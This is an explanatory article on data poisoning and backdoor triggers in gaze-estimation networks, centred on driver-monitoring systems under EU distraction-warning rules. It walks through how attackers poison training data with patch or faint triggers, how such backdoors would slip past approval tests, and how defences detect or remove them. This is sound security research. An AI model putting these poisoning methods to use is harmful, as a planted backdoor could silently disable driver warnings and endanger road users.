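# Data Poisoning and Backdoors in Gaze Estimation and Other Safety-Critical Vision Systems

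## Gaze estimation, data poisoning and backdoors: the basic ideas

Gaze estimation means working out from a camera image where a person is looking. Driver-monitoring systems use it to judge whether a driver is paying attention to the road, and gaze-controlled interfaces use it to let people select things on a screen with their eyes. Most current gaze estimators are neural networks that learn from large collections of face images, so anyone who can tamper with those images or with the training can change how the estimator behaves. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that is trained into a model and appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a driver-monitoring system with a backdoor in its gaze estimator could work normally except when the driver wears one particular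 pair of glasses, and then always register the driver's eyes as on the road.

Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, such as a digit or a type of traffic sign. A gaze estimator is a regression model, which outputs one or more continuous numbers, such as an angle. Its errors therefore vary in size, which affects how researchers measure an attack and which defences they can use.

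### From a face image to two angles

Some gaze trackers use specialised cameras and fit a geometric model to the eye. Appearance-based estimators predict gaze direction directly from an ordinary image and need only a webcam or phone camera (Du, Jia and Liu, *SecureGaze*, 2025). The images go through considerable preparation before they reach the neural network, and the review *Appearance-based Gaze Estimation With Deep Learning* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes this step as crucial.

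OpenGaze, the software toolkit behind *Evaluation of Appearance-Based Methods and Implications for Gaze-Based Applications* (2019), follows typical steps. It finds the face and six landmarks on it, estimates the head's position and orientation from them, and takes the landmarks' centre as the point where the gaze begins. It then warps the picture as if a virtual camera had taken it from a fixed distance and without tilt. *Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation in the Wild* (2015) explains that a head can shift along three axes and turn about three, and that the warp can undo four of these six movements, so the network has to handle only two.

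The network takes a crop of the result as input. Earlier methods used a crop of a single eye. *It's Written All Over Your Face* (2016) compared a full-face network with one of these methods, and full-face input is now common. A full-face crop gives an attacker more room because it includes the cheeks, forehead and glasses, where a trigger can sit without covering the eyes. Some recent designs need less preparation. *FlexGaze* (Li and Soleymani, 2026) skips face detection and head pose estimation and works from a box around the head, even when the head faces away.

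The network's successive layers of arithmetic reduce the pixels to a list of numbers, a point in the feature space, and a final layer computes the answer from that list. In the gaze models that Du and colleagues built, this last layer is a plain weighted sum. The answer is two angles, yaw for left and right and pitch for up and down. When both are zero, the person is looking at the camera.

Training sets the network's weights. Each training example pairs a face image x with a label y, which is meant to be the true gaze direction, although the training procedure does not check that it is. The network G starts with weights that give poor predictions, and a loss function measures the total error. Du and colleagues use the sum of the absolute differences between G(x) and y over all examples. An optimiser then changes every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of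 times.

True labels are also hard to collect, because someone has to seat a person before a calibrated camera and know what that person is looking at. Li and Soleymani instead used other models to estimate the gaze of 3.24 million heads in 17 public image collections. The estimates were off by 15.93° on average on a dataset with measured gaze, but they were still useful for a first round of training. Training can evidently tolerate large label errors when they are scattered, but a poisoned label is harder to tolerate because it is wrong in the same way every time the trigger appears.

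### Measuring a gaze estimator

The standard measure is the angular error, the angle in degrees between the estimated and the true gaze direction. *EyeTAG* (2026), a recent gaze-estimation paper, uses its average over a test set, as most work in the field does. If the two directions have yaw y₁ and y₂ and pitch p₁ and p₂, the angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = sin p₁ sin p₂ + cos p₁ cos p₂ cos(y₁ − y₂).

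In Li and Soleymani's tests, their larger model has an average error of 3.46° on GazeCapture, a collection of pictures from the front cameras of phones, and 10.95° on Gaze360, which has a much wider range of head positions. These errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. Always guessing the average direction of the test set would give an error of 51.48° on Gaze360 but only 7.78° on GazeCapture, because people who look at a phone all look in roughly the same direction. *Adapting Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation to Narrow-Range, Long-Duration Screen Viewing* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a system had an average error of 1.8° but its yaw estimates had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true yaw. A model can therefore have a small average error even if it barely follows the eyes, which also matters when interpreting the results of attacks.

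### Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples

The simplest poisoning makes a model worse at everything, or at one whole category of input. A buyer who tests the model on held-out data will notice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, distinguish this older aim from installing a backdoor, where the attacker wants general performance to stay the same. A backdoored model should be as accurate on clean inputs (those without a trigger) as a clean model (one without a backdoor). The held-out data contain no triggers, so the buyer won't detect the backdoor by testing on them.

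Adversarial examples are a different threat, though they can look similar from outside. The attacker leaves the training alone and searches for a small change to an input that makes a finished, honestly trained model go wrong. This attacker has to find a weakness that happens to exist, whereas a backdoor attacker puts one in and can choose the trigger freely. The trigger may be digital, which is an edit to the image, or physical, which is an object in front of the camera such as a sticker or a pair of glasses. A less firm distinction, from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), is that an adversarial change works on one image only, while a trigger works on any image. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) points to earlier work on universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a model on many images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) argues that defences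 against adversarial examples should not be expected to help against backdoors, since a backdoored network has, in a sense, learned its poisoned data correctly.

### The BadNets method, with a gaze example

Gu and colleagues described the method that later studies use as their baseline. The attacker chooses a trigger and a false output, adds the trigger to some of the training images, and relabels those images with the false output. Training then proceeds more or less as usual. In their first experiment, the network read handwritten digits and the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label in at most 0.09% of cases. The same method made a road-sign recogniser mistake stop signs with a sticky note on them for speed-limit signs.

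The backdoor works because the network has to fit a large group of clean examples and a small group of poisoned ones with the same weights. The shape of the digit predicts the label in the large group but not in the small one, where the images share only the bright pixel. Training therefore lowers the loss by building a detector for that pixel that overrides the other features. Gu and colleagues saw such detectors in the first layer of their digit network. They also found that using more poisoned examples made the backdoor more reliable but reduced accuracy on clean images.

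In a hypothetical gaze example, the training set has 10,000 face images. The attacker pastes a small red square into the corner of 500 of them and changes their labels to yaw 0°, pitch 0°. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker altered, is 5%. The target direction, the false gaze direction the attacker wants the model to output, is (0°, 0°). After training, someone tests the model on two new faces, first without and then with the red square, and tests it again after a repair.

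| | Face A | Face B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gaze (yaw, pitch) | (20°, −10°) | (−30°, 0°) | |
| Output without trigger | (18°, −8°) | (−27°, 1°) | |
| Angular error | 2.8° | 3.2° | 3.0° |
| Output with trigger | (1°, −1°) | (−2°, 0°) | |
| Attack error | 1.4° | 2.0° | 1.7° |
| Defended error | 20.9° | 28.0° | 24.5° |
| Output with trigger, after repair | (17°, −9°) | (−26°, 1°) | |
| Attack error | 19.2° | 26.0° | 22.6° |
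| Defended error | 3.1° | 4.1° | 3.6° |

For face A without the trigger, the formula gives cos θ = sin(−10°) sin(−8°) + cos(−10°) cos(−8°) cos 2° = 0.9988, so the first error is 2.8°. The attack error is the average angle between the model's output on triggered inputs and the target direction, and it is small when the attack works. The defended error is the average angle between the output on the same triggered inputs and the true direction. A small defended error means the model is right despite the trigger. Before the repair, the model passes an ordinary test with an error of 3.0°, but its error is 24.5° when the red square is in view.

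Either number can be misleading by itself. If a person is looking almost straight at the camera, a clean model will also have a small attack error for the target (0°, 0°). On a dataset like GazeCapture, a model that an attacker has forced to always output the average direction would have a defended error of about 8°, which could be mistaken for that of a mediocre estimator. It is more useful to compare both errors with those of a clean model on the same images. Averages also hide how the errors are distributed. An average attack error of 3° may mean that every output is 3° from the target, or that nine in ten hit it exactly and the tenth misses by 30°.

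Studies of classifiers avoid this difficulty by using the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the false output the attacker intended. For gaze estimation, researchers would first have to decide how close the predicted gaze must be to the attacker's target to count as a success.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only contribute images, while somebody else assigns or checks the labels. The attack then has to be clean-label, meaning that the labels of the poisoned examples look right to an inspector. Du and colleagues adapt an existing clean-label attack to gaze estimation by putting the trigger only on faces whose true gaze is already close to the target direction. The model can then learn to associate the trigger with that direction even though no label is plainly false.

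An attacker who also controls the labels can mount a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned examples carry visibly wrong labels, as in the BadNets method. Very few examples may be enough. Chen and colleagues consider an insider on a data-collection team who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. In their face recognition experiments, adding about 50 examples to a training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. In gaze estimation, the boundary between clean and dirty labels is blurred. Anyone can see that a face turned 30° to the side is not looking into the camera, but hardly anyone could spot a label that is off by 4°, and an estimator with an error of 3° to 5° would be little help in checking it.

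The strongest attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a network design and training data to an outside firm, gets back a set of weights, and accepts it if the accuracy on private test data is high enough. The firm can add any examples, change the training settings, or write weights by hand. It can also use triggers that differ from image to image, such as a slight warp of the whole picture. A customer who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it is in much the same position. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds attackers who leave no trace in the training data because they alter the weights after training, sometimes by flipping single bits in the device's memory.

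### Inspecting the data and filtering the inputs

A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) takes the training images that share a label and groups them by the trained network's internal activations. The network classifies both a real "7" and a "3" with a trigger and the label "7" as "7", but it does so through different activations, so the two tend to fall into separate groups. The method needs the complete training data, including the poisoned examples, which a customer who bought only the finished model will not have. Abbasi and colleagues judge such filters effective against many dirty-label attacks that use a fixed patch.

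Filtering at run time requires much less access, only the live inputs, the model's outputs and a few clean images. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends many copies of each incoming image with different clean images and runs them all through the model. For a clean input, the predicted classes vary widely because the blending ruins the picture, but a strong trigger tends to produce the same class each time. The filter measures the spread of the predictions by their entropy and flags the input if it is too low. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, it let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall, and on two of the three datasets Gao and colleagues report settings with no errors of either kind.

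Those are good figures for single photographs, but with a camera that takes 25 pictures a second, rejecting 1% of clean inputs means losing a good frame about every four seconds. The filter also has to run the model many times per frame instead of once, which is why Du and colleagues consider filters of this type unsuitable for gaze estimation. In addition, the filter relies on the trigger overriding whatever else is in the picture.

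### Trigger inversion: Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion means searching for a small input change that makes a suspect model behave as if the trigger were present. The defender needs the model's weights, computing power and a small set of trusted, correctly labelled images, called a clean reference set. The defender does not need the original training data or an example of the trigger.

Neural Cleanse, the standard version for classifiers, starts from the thought that a backdoor is a shortcut. In a clean model it takes a large change to turn every possible image into, say, a "4". If the model has a backdoor for "4", a change no bigger than the trigger will do it. Wang and colleagues therefore take each label in turn and search for the smallest patch that sends all other images to it. They describe a patch by a pattern Δ and a mask m with values between 0 and 1, so that the altered image is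 (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, and they minimise

loss(target label, model's output on the altered image) + λ · (sum of the mask values).

The first term favors patches that produce the target label, and the second favors small patches. The search adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that the patch still produces the target label on more than 99% of the images.

This gives one patch size per label, and a backdoor should show up as a label with an unusually small patch. Wang and colleagues score each label by taking the distance of its patch size from the median and dividing it by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. A label is suspect if its patch is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. All six backdoored models in their tests scored above 3, and all the matching clean models stayed below 2. The method was less exact about which label the attacker had chosen. In a face recogniser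 with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unlikely labels early.

A large trigger defeats the comparison because its patch is no longer unusually small. On 32-by-32-pixel images of road signs, the comparison failed once the trigger exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. Backdoors for many labels also make one another harder to detect. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) object in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that the search assumes a fixed pattern at a fixed place and misses triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. Gaze estimators pose a more basic problem because they have no list of labels to go through.

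### Repair: fine-pruning

Repair methods try to remove a backdoor from a model while keeping its normal abilities. They require the model's weights, a clean reference set and enough computing power for a little further training. Defenders can use them even if they only suspect a backdoor and don't know the trigger.

Liu and colleagues based their defence on the observation that some neurons are dormant on clean images and active when a trigger is present. In this method, called pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons of one late layer by their average activity, and removes them, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to drop. Pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser and from 77% to 13% in a spoken-digit recogniser. But an attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that normal and hidden behaviour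 share the same neurons, and pruning then destroys both.

Unlike pruning, fine-tuning (brief further training on clean images) leaves a backdoor's neurons unchanged if they are dormant on clean images, because training changes only weights that affect the model's output on the images it uses. Fine-pruning first prunes the dormant neurons, then fine-tunes the model to change the weights of any neurons that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour. The table gives the success rates of attacks that were not designed to withstand pruning.

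| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign result looks weak partly because any wrong sign counted as a success for the attacker, which is easier to achieve than one particular wrong sign.

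Both steps did worse in other tests. In their work on Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly damaged the accuracy of their own road-sign model. Further training on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93% in all four of their models with BadNets backdoors. Combining repair with inversion worked better. They added the patch that the search had found to some of the clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained for one more pass. The attack success rate dropped below 7% in every model, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Pruning has a further problem with gaze estimators. According to Du and colleagues, the backdoor in these models involves all the neurons of the feature space, so there is no separate group to cut out.

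## What cars and gaze-controlled interfaces do with a gaze reading

A false gaze direction does harm only through the software that acts on it. A driver-monitoring system uses the direction to determine whether to warn the driver, while a gaze-controlled interface treats it as a command. The same false direction can therefore be dangerous in one and nearly harmless in the other.

### From the camera to the warning

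Driver-monitoring cameras usually sit on the steering column, in the dashboard or near the rear-view mirror, and most use infrared light so that they also work at night. In each frame, the software finds the driver's face, estimates the head's position and orientation, locates the eyes and eyelids, and runs the gaze estimator. The estimator outputs two angles relative to the camera. The system stores the camera's position in the car, so it can convert these angles into a line from the driver's eyes and work out whether that line hits the windscreen, a mirror, the central display or the driver's lap. Engineers call these regions gaze zones. A timer runs while the gaze stays in a zone that counts as distraction, and the car warns the driver when the time is up.

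The zones, the timer and the warning are usually ordinary program code that uses the angles without checking them. An attacker who has poisoned the gaze model therefore doesn't need access to that code, but does need to know roughly where the camera will be. Du and colleagues used white tape as a trigger, with a target direction of (0°, 0°), which means looking at the camera. If the camera is behind the steering wheel, that output could place the driver's gaze on the instruments, which may count as a distraction.

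### The EU's drowsiness and distraction warnings

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, makes two kinds of driver warning compulsory in new cars, vans, lorries and buses. Each requirement applies first to new designs, which authorities refuse type approval (the official approval of a vehicle design) if they lack the warning, and from a second date to all new vehicles, which may not go on the road without it.

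| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| New designs | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| All new vehicles | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Switches on above | 70 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Main evidence | Steering and lane position | Gaze direction |
| Latest point for a warning | Level 8 of 9 on a sleepiness scale | 3.5 s of looking down at 50 km/h or more; 6 s at 20 km/h or more |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out the details of the drowsiness warning. Level 8 means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The system must look for signs of drowsiness in the driving itself, such as fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, or a car that wanders within its lane. Manufacturers may add physiological measures, which could include eyelid closure, but only as a supplement. A poisoned gaze model would therefore have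 little effect on a drowsiness warning that does only what the law requires.

The distraction warning depends on gaze much more directly. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) divide the driver's surroundings into three areas. The timer has to run when the driver's gaze is in Area 3, which is everything more than 30° below the horizontal at eye height, with two exceptions. The first is the windscreen and windows plus a 10° margin around them, and the second is the roof and anything inside the car more than 55° to the left or right. A manufacturer may also run the timer for parts of these excluded areas. In conditions that make the driver harder to monitor, the system may take another 1.5 seconds before it warns.

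These rules leave out a good deal of distraction. The warning need not go off when a driver looks at a phone mounted on the windscreen, or looks down for three seconds, up for one, and down again. In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023 (2023)*, the main text to which the annexes belong, the European Commission explains that it limited the rules to long visual distraction because the technology was still immature. It plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027 to cover repeated short glances and drivers whose eyes are on the road but whose minds are elsewhere. It also estimates that distraction causes 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe.

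Other countries are likely to follow the same approach. In March 2026, a United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation 183, which builds on the EU's distraction rules. The vote was 35 to 0, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The regulation was expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026, according to a June update, GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026).

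### What the tests would notice

To test the system for EU approval, a driver looks at a series of points in the car, including each knee, the lap, the gear lever and the infotainment display. The driver looks at each point at least once at 20 to 35 km/h and at least once at 50 to 65 km/h. The system misses a point if it gives no warning within 6.5 seconds at the lower speed or 4 seconds at the higher speed. After a miss, the testers try the point up to twice more, and the system fails the whole test if it misses both times.

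This test would expose a gaze model that is simply inaccurate, but it is poorly suited to finding a backdoor. By default, the European Commission requires a test driver without glasses, a hat, a mask or any facial hair except eyebrows, though manufacturers can choose to relax this. The rule is presumably meant to make the test repeatable, but it also excludes most everyday objects that could serve as physical triggers. Manufacturers must separately submit results from repeated tests with a representative group of drivers, some of whom will wear glasses. A backdoor triggered by any glasses would probably show up there as a group of missed warnings, but one triggered by a single unusual pattern on the frame would not.

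Euro NCAP, the consumer programme that awards new cars up to five stars, tests driver monitoring on a wider range of inputs than the EU's legal minimum. Its ratings are voluntary, but manufacturers design cars to score well in them. It has given points for camera-based driver monitoring since 2023, and the rating scheme that began in January 2026 includes this under Safe Driving. The programme rewards systems that recognise repeated short glances, phone use, fatigue and an unresponsive driver as well as one long look away. It also expects them to cope with differences between drivers, such as glasses and beards. An engineer would expect all these variations, and neither Euro NCAP's tests nor the EU's include a cue that an attacker has chosen in secret.

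### A driver who looks at a phone

Suppose a driver at 60 km/h spends eight seconds reading a message on a phone in their lap, 45° below the horizontal. The car's distraction warning just meets the EU's thresholds. The driver is wearing the particular pair of glasses that triggers the model's backdoor, and the backdoor's target direction is the road ahead. The angles in this example are relative to the car.

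| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| True gaze | 45° down | 45° down |
| Model's output | 43° down | 2° down |
| Gaze zone | Area 3 | Windscreen |
| Timer after 3.5 s | 3.5 s | 0 s |
| Warning | After 3.5 s and 58 m | None |
| Distance covered in 8 s | 133 m | 133 m |

With the clean model, the driver hears or feels a warning after 58 metres and can look up, but with the backdoored model the timer never starts, so the driver gets no warning. Nothing triggers a fault report either, because the camera is working, the face is in view and the gaze estimate looks normal.

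The model's output doesn't have to be close to the target direction for this to happen. Any output less than 30° below the horizontal would keep the gaze out of Area 3, so for a phone at 45°, an upward error of just over 15° is enough. For a phone at 33°, an error of 4° is enough, and an unpoisoned model may make such an error by chance. An attack can therefore work in a car even if its attack error is mediocre. For this use, researchers would learn more from measuring how often the trigger moves the estimated gaze into another zone, and how long it stays there, than from the attack error.

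How long the false readings last matters because the timer tolerates brief interruptions. Under the European Commission's rules, an image-processing error or a quick flick of the eyes must not reset it. The manufacturer decides how long an interruption may last, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds. That is little more than one frame at 25 frames a second, so two false readings in a row might restart the count at the minimum setting. If the tolerance were half a second, the false readings would have to continue for about a dozen frames. A longer tolerance makes the system more robust against an unreliable backdoor, but also makes it ignore some real glances at the road.

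An attacker could also do the opposite and make the model report an attentive driver as looking down, which would cause repeated false alarms. EU rules require that drivers be able to switch off the distraction warning or the whole system, although it turns back on the next time they start the car. A driver tired of false alarms will probably switch it off, and then has no protection even when the trigger is absent.

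A driver who merely dislikes the warnings can switch them off, and so doesn't need a backdoor. The incentive to use one is stronger in cars that steer themselves under supervision and let the driver take their hands off the wheel, because the driver usually can't turn off the monitoring without losing the assistance. A backdoor also has worse consequences in these cars, because the camera may be the main evidence that anyone is watching the road. The distraction warning can't be relied on as a backup, since the rules let it switch off while such an assistant is active and has suitable driver monitoring of its own.

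### Signals that could still raise a warning

People who look into their lap usually lower their heads and upper eyelids. A system that compares the gaze estimate with head orientation and eyelid position could detect a mismatch. EU rules allow manufacturers to use such additional inputs in the distraction warning but don't require them. The check also fails for drivers who move only their eyes, and it works only if the head and eyelid estimates are reliable.

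That assumption may be wrong. In *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gulyás (2025) installed backdoors in networks that estimate the three angles of a head's orientation. The training images came from Pandora, an automotive research dataset with images of 20 people. The trigger was a pattern of lighter and darker areas over the whole image, and the false output was a forward-facing head, with all three angles within 10° of zero. The attack worked, and was more effective with changed labels than with correct ones.

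Gulyás also found a practical way to count an attack's successes against a regression model. An output is a hit if it falls within the 10° range. A second measure counts hits only among heads that the model placed outside that range without the trigger, which excludes people who were already facing forward. The same approach would suit gaze zones. However, the thesis is limited as evidence about cars because its trigger is digital. Someone would have to alter the camera's picture inside the vehicle, and the experiments don't establish that an object in the cabin could have the same effect.

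An attacker would have to poison both the head and gaze estimators to respond to the same trigger in order to defeat the comparison between them. This is much easier if one network trained on one dataset produces both outputs than if the estimators come from different suppliers and were trained on different data. A defender therefore gains more from using estimators with separate origins than from adding more signals.

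A system can also check how gaze moves over time. Attentive drivers look at their mirrors, the speedometer and side roads, so a gaze that stays within a degree or two of one point for a minute is implausible even if each reading is plausible on its own. A backdoor that always produces one target direction would create this pattern. The EU's rules don't require this check, but it needs only the angles that the system already computes.

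Steering and lane position are measured without the cabin camera, but they would be of little help to the driver in the example. The drowsiness warning is only required to work above 70 km/h, and it detects patterns that build up as a driver tires, which an eight-second glance may not produce. The European Parliament and Council also require cars and vans to have emergency braking, which detects obstacles ahead, and emergency lane-keeping, which acts when the car is about to leave its lane. A poisoned gaze model doesn't affect either system, so they could still prevent a crash. A missed warning therefore leads to a crash only if a hazard appears while the driver is looking away and these systems also fail to deal with it.

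### Gaze as a command

In 2023, BMW introduced a lane change that the driver can confirm with a glance. When the hands-off assistant is active on a motorway, the car suggests changing lanes, for example to overtake a lorry. The driver agrees by looking at the exterior mirror on the side of the new lane, and the car moves over if traffic allows.

Here a backdoor that makes the model report a look at the road ahead would only stop the driver from confirming the lane change, and the car would stay in its lane. To cause harm, the attacker would need the model to report a glance at the mirror that never happened, which the car could take as consent. A driver who does look in the mirror may see a fast car approaching and decide against the manoeuvre. A false reading removes this check and leaves only the car's sensors to judge the gap. Du and colleagues mention a related danger, that a gaze-based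 lane-change assistant could indicate the wrong lane. Still, the attacker would have to time the false glance, because a glance counts only while the car is waiting for an answer. A trigger that was always in view would also make the driver appear to stare at the mirror for minutes, which ordinary distraction monitoring should notice.

Gaze-controlled screens usually use dwell selection, in which looking at a button for a set time presses it. That time has to be long enough for people to read a button without pressing it. If the screen is 60 centimetres away, an error of 5° moves the estimated point by about 5 centimetres, which is often enough to reach the next button. A backdoor with a fixed target direction would make the interface press whatever is at one place on the screen while the trigger is in view.

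Unlike a missed warning, this failure produces an action nobody chose, and the user can often see it happen. Someone with a mouse will notice that the pointer is stuck and stop using gaze control. A person who is paralysed and communicates by eye may have no other way to cancel the choice, or even to report that something is wrong. For such users, confirming a choice with another signal, such as a switch or a deliberate blink, is more useful than looking at a "confirm" button, because the false gaze reading could select that button too.

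### The rules on tampered training data

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. The EU has required it for new designs since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must run a management system for cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, assess the risks of each vehicle type and deal with those that come from suppliers. The regulation's annex lists threats that the assessment must consider, including software corrupted before an update. These duties are broad enough to cover a poisoned gaze model from a supplier. But the list predates most research on backdoors in driving systems and doesn't mention training data, and the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors. The protection it gives therefore depends on whether the manufacturer and the approval authority think of the problem.

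Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is much more specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or the pre-trained components of a model. However, it doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The vehicle laws are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in products covered by that section. Article 15 is not among them. The applicable articles were originally 6(1), 102 to 109 and 112, according to the copy of the Act from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University. In the amended version in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, they are 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112.

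The Act applies to vehicles indirectly, by amending the vehicle laws themselves. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles. INNOQ's *Article Browser* gives these requirements as Articles 9 to 15, which include the one on data poisoning, Article 15. The duty covers systems that check whether a driver is ready to take over from an automated car, but not the ordinary distraction warning, which falls under a different article of the General Safety Regulation. DATUREX's *Art. 107 AI Act* contains a similar addition to the EU's general law on vehicle approval, which could apply more widely. In both cases, the Commission must consider Article 15 when it writes future rules, and manufacturers have no duty under it until such rules exist.

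Both additions concern only AI that is a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, narrows this term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those that serve only convenience or user assistance. A distraction warning should qualify, but choosing a radio station by gaze should not. A glance that confirms a lane change is harder to classify because it is both a convenience and a safety check. The Commission's draft guidelines count AI for lane assistance as a safety component, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

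The same law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 15 will still not bind car manufacturers after the second date, because the exception for Section B products remains.

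Neither the fault signal nor the software check required by the warning rules would detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the car was approved. The car must display the fault signal if the distraction warning fails permanently or something blocks the camera, and a backdoored model causes neither problem. Inspectors must also be able to check the integrity of the car's software, but this check would only confirm that the car still has the approved, backdoored version.

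A privacy rule makes crashes harder to investigate. EU law requires both warning systems to delete their data immediately after processing and bars third parties from accessing it. New cars must also carry a crash recorder that stores speed, braking and the state of the safety systems, but the law doesn't require it to keep pictures of the driver. After a crash, investigators might learn that the driver got no warning, but they would probably have no images from the driver camera.

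## A piece of white tape that misleads a gaze estimator

To test a defence for gaze estimators, Du and colleagues built models with backdoors by adapting five attacks that other researchers had designed for classifiers. In a separate trial, they activated a backdoor with a real object, a piece of white tape on a person's face.

### Five attacks with a direction as the label

For a gaze estimator, the false label is a pair of angles instead of a class, and training can otherwise stay the same. Unlike an attack on a classifier, which either produces the false class or doesn't, this attack can succeed by degrees. The estimated gaze may be 1° from the target or halfway between the target and the true direction.

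The five attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNets puts the same small patch on every poisoned image. The clean-label attack adds a trigger only to images that already have the label the attacker wants. WaNet warps the whole image very slightly, always in the same way. In the input-aware attack, a second network generates a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image doesn't work on another. The invisible attack changes the pixels too little for a person to notice. A patch is the easiest of these triggers to turn into a real object. The warp and the faint edits would normally require someone to alter the image between the camera and the model.

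Du and colleagues used two public datasets, GazeCapture and MPIIFaceGaze, which has 45,000 face images of 15 people at their laptops. They measured each backdoored model's attack error and defended error before any repair. When an attack succeeds, the defended error is roughly the average angle between the target and the true gaze directions, so it depends mostly on the dataset and the target.

That angle can be fairly small. In *The susceptibility of deep regression models to imperceptible backdoor attacks*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Van de Meene (2024) tested a clean model on MPIIFaceGaze and found that its outputs were on average 10.95° from the attack's target direction. Even a perfect backdoor for that target would therefore have a defended error of only about 11°, so it makes little sense to rank attacks with different targets by their defended errors.

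Du and colleagues show that the attacks can work on gaze estimators, but they don't state what share of the training images they poisoned, so it's unclear how much of a dataset an attacker would have to control.

### Clean labels without classes

A clean-label attack on a classifier poisons only images that belong to the target class. Gaze directions don't form classes, so Du and colleagues set a tolerance, δ, and poison only images whose labels lie within δ of the target.

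A small δ leaves few images to poison, while a large δ pairs the trigger with many gaze directions, which makes it harder for the network to associate the trigger with one of them. Another problem, common to all clean-label attacks, is that the rest of the image already predicts the label. If the eyes and head show that someone is looking at the camera, the network can fit the example without using the trigger.

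Vidican (2024) ran into both problems in another Delft bachelor's thesis, *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Models*. The target was (0°, 0°) and the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. Only 1,068 images, about 3% of the training set, had both angles within roughly 3° of the target. With their labels unchanged, the attack error stayed between 10° and 14° in every version Vidican tried. That is only slightly better than the 15.2° error for another pattern, which Vidican judged the network had not learned.

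Vidican then set the labels of the poisoned images to exactly (0°, 0°), and the best attack error fell to 2.6°. No label angle changed by more than about 3°, which is too little for an inspector to see, so the attack would pass for a clean-label one even though its labels are slightly false. A defender could still find it by checking the numeric labels, because a thousand images with exactly the same gaze direction would be very unusual in measured data.

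Gulyás's head pose attack also worked much better with changed labels than with correct ones. About 27% of the images already showed the target, a forward-facing head. Gulyás added a brightness pattern to all of them and left the labels correct. The resulting model placed 54% of triggered test images in the forward-facing range, compared with the roughly 27% that a clean model would have placed there. With changed labels, poisoning 5% of the training set was enough for a success rate of 99.95%.

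### Tape on four faces

For the physical trial, Du and colleagues digitally added white squares to training images and set the target direction to (0°, 0°). They then put real white tape on the faces of four participants, who looked at a 24-inch monitor while a webcam recorded them. The attack error was 0.98° to 1.71° with the tape and 9.77° to 18.9° without it.

The tape result is good evidence of a working backdoor. People looking around a monitor look in many directions, yet the model's outputs were on average within 2° of the camera's direction, the target the attacker had chosen in advance. A patch that merely disrupted the model's predictions would probably scatter them.

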